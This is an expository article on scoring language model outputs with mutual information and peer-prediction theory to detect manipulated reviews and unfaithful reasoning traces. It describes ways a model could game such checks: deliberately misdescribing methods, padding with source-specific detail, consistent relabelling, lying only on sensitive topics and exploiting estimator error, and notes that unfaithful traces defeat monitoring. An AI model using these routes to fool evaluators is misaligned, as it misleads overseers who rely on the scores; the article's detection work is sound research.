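# Detecting Manipulated or Unfaithful Language Model Outputs with Mutual Information

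## Scoring outputs by the information they share

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Researchers use it to evaluate language models when there is no correct answer to compare with. They estimate how much information a text shares with other texts about the same source, or how well a model's written reasoning predicts the answer that follows it. A low value suggests that the text may not reflect its source, or that the reasoning may have little connection to the answer. The *report* is the text being evaluated, such as a summary, review, translation or answer. A *peer report* is another output about the same source, used for comparison, and may itself be wrong.

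Reviews of scientific papers show why such a score is useful. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reviewed 100 papers from ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, under about thirty instructions. One instruction was to write detailed, accurate notes on the paper. Another, called "Method Shift", was to write notes that make the paper appear to use a significantly different method while keeping its terminology and claimed results. The model then turned each set of notes into a review using the same template, so the honest and dishonest reviews look alike.

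They then asked GPT-4o-mini which of two reviews was better. A language model in this role is an *LLM judge*, and its scores here reflect how often a kind of review won its comparisons. Without access to the paper, the judge gave the Method Shift reviews 0.913 and the faithful ones 0.909. The reviews that human referees had written got 0.383. The gap of 0.004 is too small to mean much, but a review that misdescribes the method should not do as well as one that gets it right. The judge cannot tell from a fluent review alone whether its account of the method is true. With the paper in the prompt, the judge scored faithful reviews higher, at 0.698 against 0.615 for Method Shift reviews, so anyone who can show the judge the source should do so.

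Robertson and Koyejo also showed the same model two reviews, without the paper, and asked whether they seemed to come from the same source. Faithful reviews got 0.901 on the score built from those answers, and Method Shift reviews got 0.758. Method Shift reviews plausibly scored lower because a review with an invented method has less in common with the other reviews of the same paper. This explanation requires that enough of the other reviews described the real method.

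### Peer prediction

The question about a common source arose in a branch of economics long before it arose for language models. Someone who collects restaurant reviews, or surveys people about whether they have committed a crime, cannot check what people report. Paying people to agree with each other works badly, because everybody can agree by always giving the same answer, and anyone who thinks she is in the minority has a reason to lie. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, trace a better method to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. Each person's information is related to her peers' information, so the organiser can use her report to forecast a peer's report and pay her by the accuracy of the forecast. This family of methods is called *peer prediction*. The original version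 was hard to use in practice because the organiser had to know in advance how people's observations relate to one another.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by asking respondents both to answer and to predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents answer "yes" where a randomly chosen peer predicted 20%. In the form that Kong and Schoenebeck give, a "yes" then earns log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while the more common "no" earns only log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Respondents tend to expect that others underestimate how common their own view is, so a respondent can expect to score best by answering honestly, even if she believes that few people agree with her. Prelec's proof requires an unlimited number of respondents. Later methods kept the comparison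 with a baseline, which gives an answer credit for being more common than expected and none for popularity alone.

A different baseline suits settings where few people look at each item but each person looks at many, such as image labelling or peer grading in online courses. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes paying a worker when her yes/no judgement of an item matches a peer's, then subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which is estimated from how often each of them answers "yes" on other items. If both workers always answer "yes", they always agree, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Two workers who answer by tossing biased coins also earn nothing on average. Workers earn money on average only when their agreement depends on the particular item, which requires them to look at it.

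Kong and Schoenebeck found the common principle. They proposed paying each person the mutual information between her report and a peer's, which makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. Any lie is a way of processing what she observed, and by the *data processing inequality*, altering one variable without further access to the other cannot raise their mutual information. They showed that Prelec's score is, in expectation, a form of mutual information, and that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is one too when both workers are honest and more often right than wrong. They also proved that a scheme with no advance knowledge of how observations are distributed cannot pay strictly more for honest reports than for consistently relabelled ones, such as when everyone swaps "good" and "bad".

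The work described so far concerned people choosing among a few fixed answers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to free text written by models, using a language model to estimate how much more probable one review becomes given another. Part of the motivation was a weakness in LLM judges: GPT-4o gave reviews significantly higher scores when the researchers added the same meaningless sentences to every one.

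### Definitions

Let X be one model's report on a randomly chosen source, and let Y be a peer report on the same source. The *joint distribution* P(x, y) gives the probability that reports x and y occur together. The *product distribution* P(x)P(y) gives the probability of the same pair if the two reports were independent. Sampling from the product distribution only requires pairing a report on one source with a peer report on another. Such a *shuffled pair* is the baseline for independence and serves the same purpose as the expected agreement that Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract.

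An *f-divergence* measures how different two distributions P and Q are:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(z) · f( P(z) / Q(z) )

The sum runs over all outcomes z, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio P(z)/Q(z) is how many times as likely z is under P as under Q. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative.

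*f-mutual information* is the f-divergence between the joint distribution and the product distribution:

I_f(X; Y) = Σ P(x)P(y) · f( P(x, y) / [P(x)P(y)] )

Different choices of f give different measures, and two of them matter most for scoring text. With f(t) = t log t the divergence is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), and the result is ordinary mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log( P(x, y) / [P(x)P(y)] )

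The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural and the bit if it has base 2. With f(t) = ½|t − 1| the divergence is the *total variation distance*, and the result is TVD-MI:

TVD-MI = ½ Σ | P(x, y) − P(x)P(y) |

TVD-MI lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted through a guessing game. A player sees a pair of reports that is equally likely to be real or shuffled, and guesses which it is. A player who knows both distributions and guesses as well as possible is right with probability ½(1 + TVD-MI), which rises from chance when TVD-MI is 0 to certainty when it is 1. Robertson and Koyejo applied this game to text by asking a language model whether two reports were about the same source.

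Conventions differ between papers. Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the factor ½, so their total variation figures are twice as large. Robertson and Koyejo include it in their definition but omit it when they describe their implementation, although the quantity they compute there still has a maximum of 1. Kong and Schoenebeck also invert the ratio inside f and use −log as the function that yields KL divergence, which changes the formula but not the mutual information.

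Using these measures on reports assumes that the two reports are independent of each other once the source is fixed, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) state in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. Under this assumption, any dependence between the reports across sources must come from the source. Reports from two models with the same training data or the same flaws can violate the assumption, and the information they share may then not be about the source.

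### An example with numbers

Two models, A and B, answer many yes/no questions. Each answers "yes" half the time, and they agree on 80% of the questions. Each cell below gives the joint probability, with the product probability in brackets.

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.25) |
| **A: no** | 0.10 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.25) |

Each of the four cells differs from its baseline by 0.15, so the differences add up to 0.60, and the TVD-MI is half of that, 0.30. Kong and Schoenebeck would report the full 0.60. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is also 0.30, which is the 80% agreement minus the 50% expected from two independent models that each answer "yes" half the time.

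For mutual information, the two cells where the models agree have a ratio of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and the two where they disagree have a ratio of 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. So

I = 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats,

or about 0.28 bits. The two logarithms are worth a look on their own. An agreeing pair contributes about +0.47 and a disagreeing pair about −0.92, and mutual information is the average of these contributions over many questions. A single pair therefore has a score, but a noisy one. The 2025 method of Xu and colleagues works with this pair-level quantity.

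Each number is hard to interpret without its maximum. Two models that always agree on balanced yes/no questions reach a TVD-MI of 0.5 and a mutual information of 1 bit, so the models in the example have 60% of the possible TVD-MI and 28% of the possible mutual information. With M equally likely answers, the maximums are 1 − 1/M for TVD-MI and log M for mutual information. For free text, where the number of possible reports is enormous, the maximum TVD-MI is practically 1 and mutual information has no useful upper bound.

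Changing the example a little shows what the measures respond to:

- Suppose both models answer "yes" to 90% of the questions without reading them. They agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is more than before, and both measures are 0.
- Suppose B replaces a random half of its answers with coin flips. Agreement falls to 65% and TVD-MI halves to 0.15, while mutual information drops to about 0.05 nats, roughly a quarter of what it was.
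- Suppose B reverses every answer. Agreement falls to 20%, yet TVD-MI is still 0.30 and mutual information still 0.19 nats, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which counts only matching answers, drops to −0.30.

These figures assume that the true probabilities are known. In practice somebody has to estimate them from a limited number of reports.

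Researchers test such a score on reports whose quality they already know, and summarise the result as an AUC or a Cohen's d. *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank bad cases above good ones. *Cohen's d* is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention a d of 0.5 is a medium effect, but it corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.64 when the scores in both groups are bell-shaped and equally spread.

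### Informative, correct, useful, faithful

f-mutual information measures whether a report is *informative*: whether knowing the report changes what one should expect a peer report on the same source to contain. People who run these checks usually care about something else, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A report is *correct* if what it claims is true. In the example with 80% agreement, suppose that A and B are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Each is then either right about 89% of the time or wrong about 89% of the time, since reversing both sets of answers leaves their agreement unchanged. Without the assumption of independent mistakes, 80% agreement is consistent with any average accuracy from 10% to 90%. The ICLR reviews show a milder gap between shared information and correctness. Robertson and Koyejo included reviews that subtly altered the paper's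 experimental results, and these got a TVD-MI of 0.893, close to the 0.901 of the faithful reviews. A review can get one crucial number wrong and still share nearly everything else with its peers. Robertson and Koyejo state that their method measures information shared with peers, "not correctness".

A high score does not show that a report is *useful*, meaning that it helps the reader, so usefulness needs its own test. In the same experiment, reviews written from two or three sentences of notes per section scored 0.894, far above the Method Shift reviews and again close to the faithful ones. The human referees' reviews scored lower, at 0.818, probably because they shared less with a pool of reviews that came almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini, and not because the referees did a worse job. Xu and colleagues (2026) accordingly distinguish a score's agreement with human ratings from its resistance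 to gaming. A score resists gaming if it falls under *degradation* (a change that removes or corrupts information about the task) and does not rise under *score inflation* (a change that aims at a higher score without adding such information). In their experiments, LLM judges agreed best with human ratings but could still be manipulated.

The word *faithful* has two meanings in this field. A faithful report preserves what its source says, which is how Robertson and Koyejo use the word for their honest reviews. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach the answer. For example, a model might recommend rejecting a paper because the authors' university is obscure, after writing a trace that discusses weak experiments and ends with "so I recommend rejection". The trace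 predicts the recommendation perfectly, and every criticism in it may be true, but it is unfaithful because the experiments did not drive the decision. A faithful trace can also lead to a wrong answer.

Mutual information can help evaluate language models in two ways. Comparing a report with a peer report could show that the report lost or corrupted information about the source that other outputs kept. Comparing a reasoning trace with the answer could show that the trace carries little information about what the model went on to do, in which case people can't rely on traces to monitor the model.

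## Which manipulations lower the score and which do not

Comparing a report with its peers is a useful check only if tampering with the report lowers the score. The data processing inequality guarantees that a large class of tampering cannot raise the score. The four-step proof also shows which changes leave the score unchanged.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be the report that a model would give honestly, and let Y be a peer report on the same source. The model submits X′ instead, which it produces from X by some rule. The rule may involve chance, such as "toss a coin and reverse the answer on heads", so P(x′ | x) stands for the probability that the honest report x turns into x′. The only restriction is that the rule uses nothing about Y beyond what X already reveals. Then, for every convex f,

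I_f(X′; Y) ≤ I_f(X; Y).

The proof follows the ratio inside f, r(x, y) = P(x, y) / [P(x)P(y)].

1. Because the rule looks only at X, the altered report has the joint distribution P(x′, y) = Σ P(x′ | x) · P(x, y), where the sum runs over the honest reports x.
2. Divide both sides by P(x′)P(y). By Bayes' rule, P(x′ | x)P(x)/P(x′) equals P(x | x′), so the new ratio is r′(x′, y) = Σ P(x | x′) · r(x, y). This is a weighted average of the old ratios. Each weight is the probability that the honest report x lies behind the altered report x′.
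3. For a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality). So f(r′(x′, y)) ≤ Σ P(x | x′) · f(r(x, y)).
4. Multiply by P(x′)P(y) and sum over all x′ and y. The left side becomes I_f(X′; Y). On the right, P(x′)P(x | x′) is the joint probability of x and x′, and summing it over x′ leaves P(x), so the right side becomes I_f(X; Y).

Altering a report therefore averages ratios together, which pulls them towards 1, the value for independent reports. The same result follows from the guessing game without algebra. A player with the honest reports could alter them herself before guessing, so a player with only the altered reports cannot do better.

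The table below shows what happens in the example with 80% agreement when A alters its answers and B does not.

| What A does | Ratio for matching answers | Ratio for differing answers | TVD-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Reverses a random 2% of answers | 1.576 | 0.424 | 0.288 |
| Reverses a random quarter | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Reverses a random half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
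| Reverses a random 90% | 0.52 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| Reverses every answer | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 |

Always answering "yes" also gives 0, because that single report averages 1.6 and 0.4 with equal weight. Reversing a random share q of the answers gives a score of 0.30 × |1 − 2q|. The score falls until half the answers are false and then rises again, so a model that falsifies 90% of its answers scores higher than one that falsifies 25%.

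Rare lies also lower the score only slightly. The inequality gives the direction of the change but not a minimum size. If a model misreports one document in fifty, its score drops by 0.012 here, which would be hard to notice in an average over many documents, even if that one document is the reason for running the check.

### The incentive to report honestly

A model's reward, such as a training reward or a place in a ranking, could be set to rise with the f-mutual information between its report and a peer's. The inequality applies to the peer's report just as it did to Y, whether the peer reports honestly, lies or answers at random. So the model cannot increase its reward by altering its own report, and economists call leaving the report unchanged a dominant strategy.

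Kong and Schoenebeck prove that when an honest participant starts to distort her reports, everyone else's expected payment falls or stays the same, because mutual information is symmetric. A participant's low score may therefore mean that the peer distorted her report. Finding out which of the two reports lost the information requires comparing both with reports from other peers.

They also account for the effort of reading. A model that reads a random share of the sources and reports something unrelated on the rest gets at most that share of the full f-mutual information. Its reward therefore falls at least in proportion to its effort, so its best choice is to read either everything or nothing. Which is better depends on how much effort reading takes and on what the model's peers do, since reading brings no reward if none of them read the sources.

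These guarantees rest on several premises, and each can fail in practice.

- **The model uses only its own observation.** A model that can see the peer report can copy from it and raise the score as far as it likes. What counts as the model's "own observation" is also less obvious for a summary than for a yes/no answer, and padding exploits this.
- **The models do not coordinate.** If A and B share a source of randomness or an agreed convention, A's altered report can depend on B's report through that channel, and the first step of the proof fails.
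- **The scorer measures the true quantity.** Kong and Schoenebeck assume infinitely many similar questions, so that the observed frequencies equal the probabilities. Scores from real text are estimates, and an alteration can raise an estimate while the true value falls.
- **The expected score is what matters.** *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* points out that the usual guarantees concern expected scores and assume that participants value them linearly. A flag that goes up below some threshold is not linear. An alteration that lowers the average score but makes it more erratic could get past such a threshold more often than an honest report.

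Even when every premise holds, honesty may only tie with other strategies. Every report earns 0 if the peer always gives the same answer, and every report earns the same amount if the payment is a flat fee. For this reason, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) adds a second condition to its definition of a dominantly truthful scheme: a participant who expects the others to be honest must earn strictly more by reporting honestly than by giving an uninformative report.

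### Relabelling

Reversing every answer does not lower the score, as the last row of the table shows. Different honest reports become different altered reports, so no averaging takes place. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling, such as shifting every grade up by one and turning the top grade into the bottom one. Robertson and Koyejo remark that honest reporting is the unique maximiser when f is strictly convex and the signals are not degenerate, but this is correct only if relabelled honest reports count as honest.

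Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honest reporting scores strictly higher than every strategy other than a relabelling, provided that f is strictly convex, at least one peer is honest, and no two pairs of reports (x, y) have the same ratio. The last condition is stronger than necessary. The 80% example violates it, since both agreeing cells have a ratio of 1.6, but reversing a quarter of the answers still lowers the score. The proof only needs the reports that an alteration mixes together to have different ratios for some peer report y.

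TVD-MI does not meet even the first condition. Its f(t) = ½|t − 1| consists of two straight lines that meet at t = 1, and averaging values on the same line does not lower the score. Suppose A distinguishes a firm "yes" from a tentative one. B says "yes" to 90% of the questions where A is firm and 70% of those where A is tentative, and the two kinds are equally common. If A reports both as plain "yes", discarding the information about its confidence, the agreement is again 80%. Mutual information falls from about 0.21 to 0.19 nats, but TVD-MI stays at 0.30 because both kinds of "yes" made a "yes" from B more likely.

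A free-text report can therefore lose detail without lowering its TVD-MI, as long as the remaining text still matches the right peers. This may partly explain why the reviews written from very short notes did so well in the ICLR experiment.

Kong and Schoenebeck's impossibility result shows that no formula can remove the problem of relabelling using the reports alone. Suppose that in one world everyone swaps "good" and "bad" in their reports, and in another the observations themselves are swapped and everyone is honest. The scorer receives the same reports in both, so a scheme that rewarded honesty more in one world would reward lying more in the other. To avoid this, the scorer needs some information about the observations in advance. Kong and Schoenebeck are not very worried, since relabelling takes as much effort as honesty and seems to them unnatural and risky. This is less reassuring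 for a language model, which can apply a fixed rule to thousands of documents with no extra effort. A small amount of outside knowledge helps. If A and B are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, A is right on either 89% or 11% of the questions, so ten questions with known answers would nearly always show which.

An LLM used as a scorer also uses outside knowledge of what words mean. Xu and colleagues (2026) treat a review as degraded if its verdict is reversed but its wording and structure are kept. A consistent reversal is a relabelling, so the true f-mutual information need not fall. If an LLM-based score does fall, that is because the LLM gives matching verdicts a higher score, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rewards them. This protects against reversed verdicts, but the protection does not come from the data processing inequality.

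### A measure that exempts only relabelling

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) proposes a different measure, which gives the strongest result that the impossibility allows. This measure, *determinant-based mutual information* (DMI), is the absolute value of the determinant of the square table of the two reports' joint probabilities. It is not an f-mutual information, but it obeys the data processing inequality. For the 80% example, DMI is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. With only two possible answers, DMI is always half of TVD-MI.

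Altering a report multiplies DMI by the absolute determinant of the table of probabilities P(x′ | x), where x is the original answer and x′ is the altered one. If a random quarter of yes/no answers are reversed, the determinant is 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5, so DMI halves. The absolute determinant is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the alteration just relabels the answers. Any other alteration lowers DMI, as long as the honest reports have a DMI above 0.

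DMI also avoids the assumption that the scorer knows the true quantity. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) states that no estimator of ordinary mutual information from a finite sample is exactly right on average. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that a fixed number of samples allows such an estimate only for a polynomial in the joint probabilities, and mutual information contains a logarithm. DMI avoids this problem because it uses a determinant, which is a polynomial. Kong splits the questions into two groups, counts the answer pairs in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. On average, the product is proportional to DMI squared. In Kong's illustration, two people answer eleven yes/no questions and mostly disagree. The determinants are −6 and −4, and the payment is +24, so neither person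 would gain by switching answers to match the other.

With C possible answers, the guarantee for expected payments holds exactly when there are at least 2C questions, which means four for yes/no questions. It still requires that participants do not communicate and that each applies the same rule to every question. Kong defends the second assumption by noting that each participant gets the questions in a separate random order. But a language model can violate that assumption by recognising a sensitive topic and lying only about that topic.

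Kong also shows that such scores rank participants correctly when everyone's reports are independent given the true answer and at least three participants are informative. Under these conditions, DMI between two participants is proportional to the product of their DMIs with the truth. The participant with the higher squared DMI with the truth therefore has the higher expected payment, however good or bad the remaining peers are. The ranking still does not distinguish participants who are reliably wrong from those who are reliably right.

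DMI has these properties, but it requires both reports to come from the same fixed list of answers, so free text must first be reduced to a few categories. The determinant is also 0 whenever a participant never uses one of the answers. On a three-point scale, a reviewer who never says "unsure" gets 0, even if every "good" and "bad" is informative. A reviewer also gets 0 if their "unsure" and "bad" answers imply the same thing about what a peer will say. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* explains that later work introduced a broader family, volume mutual information, partly because DMI does not necessarily give the best incentive for effort.

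### Padding with source-specific detail

In Kong and Schoenebeck's setting, a participant observes one answer from a short list, and honesty means reporting that answer. A model that summarises a document has observed the whole document, and even its most honest summary leaves most of it out. The data processing inequality guarantees only that processing X cannot raise the score. If X is the honest summary, a longer report that draws on the rest of the document is not a processed version of X, so it may score higher. If X is everything the model read, the inequality does apply, but then a full transcript scores at least as high as any summary, whether or not a reader wants the extra information.

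In the extreme case, a report contains a unique identifier for its document. Let D be the document, and suppose as before that the reports are independent given D. Every report is then a processed version of D, so none can score above I_f(D; Y), the f-mutual information between the document and the peer report Y. A report with the identifier reaches this limit because anyone with a catalogue of the documents can recover D from it.

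Suppose that A stops answering and submits only the question number, while B always gives the same answer to the same question. TVD-MI nevertheless rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the maximum for balanced yes/no answers. If B also adds the question number, TVD-MI rises to 1 − 1/N for N equally likely questions, which is 0.99 for 100 questions.

The first half of that example assumes a scorer who knows how B answers every question. A language model that compares two texts has to find the overlap in the texts themselves, so padding works best with details that the peer reports are likely to mention too, such as titles, names, dates and exact figures. Robertson and Koyejo prompt GPT-4o-mini to consider shared specific details, facts or entities when it judges whether two responses have the same source.

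Robertson and Koyejo concede that their guarantee does not cover an agent that adds as much source-specific detail as possible, useful or not, and they did not test such an agent. They note that TVD-MI has an upper limit, which restricts how far the score can rise, but a padded report could still rank above an honest one. They suggest task-specific constraints, richer critics and additional quality controls as possible remedies.

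One repair is to count only the information that two reports share beyond details any report could contain. This can work for something broad, such as the topic. It fails for a unique identifier, because once the document is fixed, two independently written reports share no further information and every score is 0. The evaluator can instead delete titles, names and reference numbers from all reports before scoring them, although a model could still use other details that identify the document.

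### When the score is only an estimate

Padding escapes the guarantee even when the scorer knows the true f-mutual information. For alterations that the inequality does cover, there remains the error of the estimate. Xu and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee that allows for it. Let S(X, Y) be the estimated score, and suppose that for every alteration σ in some class, the expected estimate differs from the true value by at most e. Then

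E[S(σ(X), Y)] ≤ I_f(σ(X); Y) + e ≤ I_f(X; Y) + e ≤ E[S(X, Y)] + 2e.

The first step applies the error bound to the altered report, the second applies the data processing inequality, and the third applies the error bound to the honest report, so the class must include leaving the report unchanged. An alteration can therefore raise the expected score by at most 2e, and any alteration that lowers the true value by more than 2e lowers the expected score.

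With e = 0.05 in the running example, reversing a quarter of the answers is certain to lower the expected score, because the true value drops by 0.15, which is more than 2e = 0.10. A lower expected score is guaranteed only when A reverses more than a sixth of its answers, so reversing 2% may not lower it.

The difficulty is that e must cover every alteration. An estimator may be accurate on ordinary reviews and summaries but far off on text its language model rarely handles, such as text full of odd symbols or repeated filler. Manipulation tends to produce such text, and optimising a model against the score will push it towards text where the error is largest and in its favour. An e measured on honest reports is therefore a poor guide to the error on manipulated ones, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

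The direction of the error depends on the estimator. A yes/no critic that tries to tell real pairs from shuffled ones cannot overestimate the true TVD-MI on average, so strange text can lower the expected score but cannot raise it above the true value. If the shuffled pairs also contain the altered reports, an alteration can raise the expected score by at most the amount by which the critic underrated the honest report. That amount can still matter. When Robertson and Koyejo switched the case of every fifth character in summaries of Reddit posts, the estimate rose by 0.07, even though the change adds no information. For free text, the true TVD-MI may be close to 1, in which case the bound only prevents the expected score from exceeding 1.

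Scores built from a language model's probabilities have no such upper limit, because the model's estimate of a ratio can be too high or too low. No one can calculate e for free text, because that requires knowing the true f-mutual information. Testing a manipulation is therefore the only way to learn how it affects a score.

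## Estimating shared information from text

With yes/no answers, four counts are enough to estimate every probability in the definitions. Counting does not work for free text, because almost no report occurs twice. Suppose someone collects 200 pairs of summaries and each summary appears only once. A table of how often each pair occurs would suggest perfect dependence, with a TVD-MI of 1 − 1/200 = 0.995 and a mutual information of ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats. Randomly re-pairing the summaries gives the same figures, so the counts cannot show whether the summaries are related.

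A language model has learned from other text which statements tend to occur together. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this to revive the original peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, with the model supplying a rough version of the advance knowledge the method requires. Surprisingly, they note, a written review may be easier to score this way than a star rating, which gives the model little information. However, every estimate depends on the model that makes it.

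### The same-source critic

Robertson and Koyejo estimate TVD-MI with a *same-source critic*, a language model that judges whether two reports are about the same source. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect a report and a peer report on each of many sources.
2. Form matched pairs, in which both reports are about the same source, and shuffled pairs.
3. Show the critic each pair without revealing which kind it is, and record the label "same" or "different".
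4. Compute the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of matched pairs that the critic labels "same", and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of shuffled pairs that it labels "different".
5. The score is TPR + TNR − 1.

Suppose the critic labels 170 of 200 matched pairs and 30 of 200 shuffled pairs "same". The TPR and TNR are both 0.85, so the score is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. For a second model, which manipulates its reports, the critic labels 120 of 200 matched pairs and 30 of 200 shuffled pairs "same". The TPR falls to 0.60, so the score is 0.60 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.45.

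Each model needs its own shuffled pairs. If the second model wrote vague reports that could fit any source, the critic might label 90 of its 200 shuffled pairs "same", and the score would drop to 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15. Reusing the first model's shuffled pairs would incorrectly give 0.45.

The score is a lower bound on TVD-MI, whatever the critic's quality. Let A be the set of pairs that the critic labels "same". The TPR is the probability of A under the joint distribution, and 1 − TNR is its probability under the product distribution, so

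TPR + TNR − 1 = Σ [ P(x, y) − P(x)P(y) ], summed over the pairs in A.

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the pairs whose difference is positive, because any other choice leaves out positive terms or includes negative ones. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences are equal in total size. The largest possible sum is therefore half of Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|, which is the TVD-MI. In the example with 80% agreement, a critic that labels all matching answers "same" gets 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30, the full TVD-MI. A critic that labels only "yes"–"yes" pairs "same" gets 0.40 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.15.

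The bound applies to the critic's true rates, and the rates in a sample can exceed it by luck. It also requires a critic chosen in advance, because keeping the highest score from ten prompts partly selects for luck. Someone who tries several prompts should choose one using one set of pairs and compute its score on another.

Both models' scores are lower bounds, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.45 may mean that the second model's reports carry less information, or that this critic is worse at recognising information in the second model's writing. For detailed free text, the true TVD-MI is probably close to 1 for both models, in which case the gap mostly reflects how easily the critic finds the overlap. The gap can still be useful, but the data processing inequality does not guarantee that it will be.

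### The prompt behind the published scores

The critic prompt that Robertson and Koyejo print has three labels instead of two. It contains the name of the task, such as peer review of scientific papers, and two responses, with instructions to judge whether the responses show evidence of the same task or source. The critic is to consider shared details, similar topics, and overlap that would be unlikely between different sources. It then rates the "information gain" as "Significant" (clear evidence of a common source), "Little" (some shared elements but also differences) or "No" (no evidence). The critic may reason in writing first, but only the label enters the score.

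Their formulas cover two labels, so anyone who reuses the prompt has to decide what "Little Gain" is worth. Suppose the critic gives these labels:

| | Significant | Little | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 matched pairs | 130 | 40 | 30 |
| 200 shuffled pairs | 6 | 24 | 170 |

Counting "Little" as "same" gives 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, counting it as "different" gives 0.65 − 0.03 = 0.62, and giving it half credit gives 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66. All three are valid lower bounds, because a critic that answers ½ is equivalent to one that tosses a coin between the two labels. The evaluator must choose one rule before seeing the results and use it for every model.

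The wording differs from the theory in two further ways. The best critic labels a pair "same" whenever it is even slightly more likely to be matched than shuffled, but "clear evidence" suggests a much stricter standard. The phrase "same task" is also ambiguous, since two reviews of different papers both come from the task of reviewing papers. A critic that applies the phrase literally will label too many shuffled pairs "same". Both problems can loosen the lower bound, but neither invalidates it. Replacing "same task" with "same paper" or "same document" avoids the ambiguity.

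A language model's answer can also depend on which report comes first, so Robertson and Koyejo run the critic on each pair of reports in both orders. With thirty kinds of report, this makes 870 comparisons per source.

### A factor of two in the published formulas

Robertson and Koyejo drop the ½ when they describe the critic. In an appendix, they also equate TVD-MI with (TPR + TNR − 1)/2 when matched and shuffled pairs are equally common. For the 80% example with the best critic, their definition gives 0.30, the version without the ½ gives 0.60, and the appendix formula gives 0.15.

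The correct figure is 0.30. With f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the best critic's TPR + TNR − 1 equals the TVD-MI exactly. Without the ½, the f-mutual information is twice as large, so TPR + TNR − 1 is at most half of it. The appendix formula is correct for two other variables, whether a pair of reports is really matched and how the critic labels it. In the table of those variables, each of the four cells differs from its baseline by (TPR + TNR − 1)/4, so half the sum of the absolute differences is (TPR + TNR − 1)/2. This is the information the critic's label carries about whether the pair is matched, not the information the two reports share.

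Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the ½ throughout and code the critic's answers as +½ and −½. Subtracting the average answer over shuffled pairs from the average over matched pairs then gives TPR + TNR − 1, as it would with answers coded as 1 and 0. Coding them as +1 and −1 doubles every score. Before comparing figures from different papers, it helps to check whether a perfect critic would score 1 in each.

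### Why total variation needs only a yes/no answer

The critic's lower bound is one case of a *variational form* that exists for every f-divergence. A convex curve lies on or above its tangent lines. The highest line with slope T that stays below the curve f is T·t − f\*(T), where f\* is a function called the convex conjugate of f. So for any ratio r and any slope T,

f(r) ≥ T·r − f\*(T).

Now let a critic choose a slope T(x, y) for each pair of reports. Multiplying by P(x)P(y) turns r into the joint probability P(x, y), and summing over all pairs gives

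I_f(X; Y) ≥ average of T over matched pairs − average of f\*(T) over shuffled pairs.

The two sides are equal when the critic T(x, y) is the slope of f at the true ratio r(x, y). How hard the critic is to learn therefore depends on how many different slopes f has.

For total variation, f(t) = ½|t − 1| has slope −½ below 1 and +½ above it, and f\*(T) = T for T between −½ and ½. The best critic's output therefore depends only on whether the ratio r exceeds 1, meaning that the pair is more likely to be matched than shuffled. For KL divergence, the slope at r is 1 + log r and f\*(T) = e^(T−1), so the best critic must output a different value for each ratio. For example, it must distinguish a pair that is ten times as likely to be matched as shuffled from one that is a million times as likely, while the best critic for total variation gives both the same value.

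*Direct* estimation also uses estimated ratios, inserting them into the definition of mutual information. The table compares the methods on the 80% example. The last column shows the results for a model that overestimates the strength of the evidence, giving ratios of 4 and 0.25 instead of 1.6 and 0.4.

| Estimate | Correct ratios | Exaggerated ratios |
|---|---|---|
| KL, direct (nats) | 0.19 | 0.83 |
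| KL, variational (nats) | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| Total variation, direct, from matched pairs | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Total variation, direct, from shuffled pairs | 0.30 | 0.94 |
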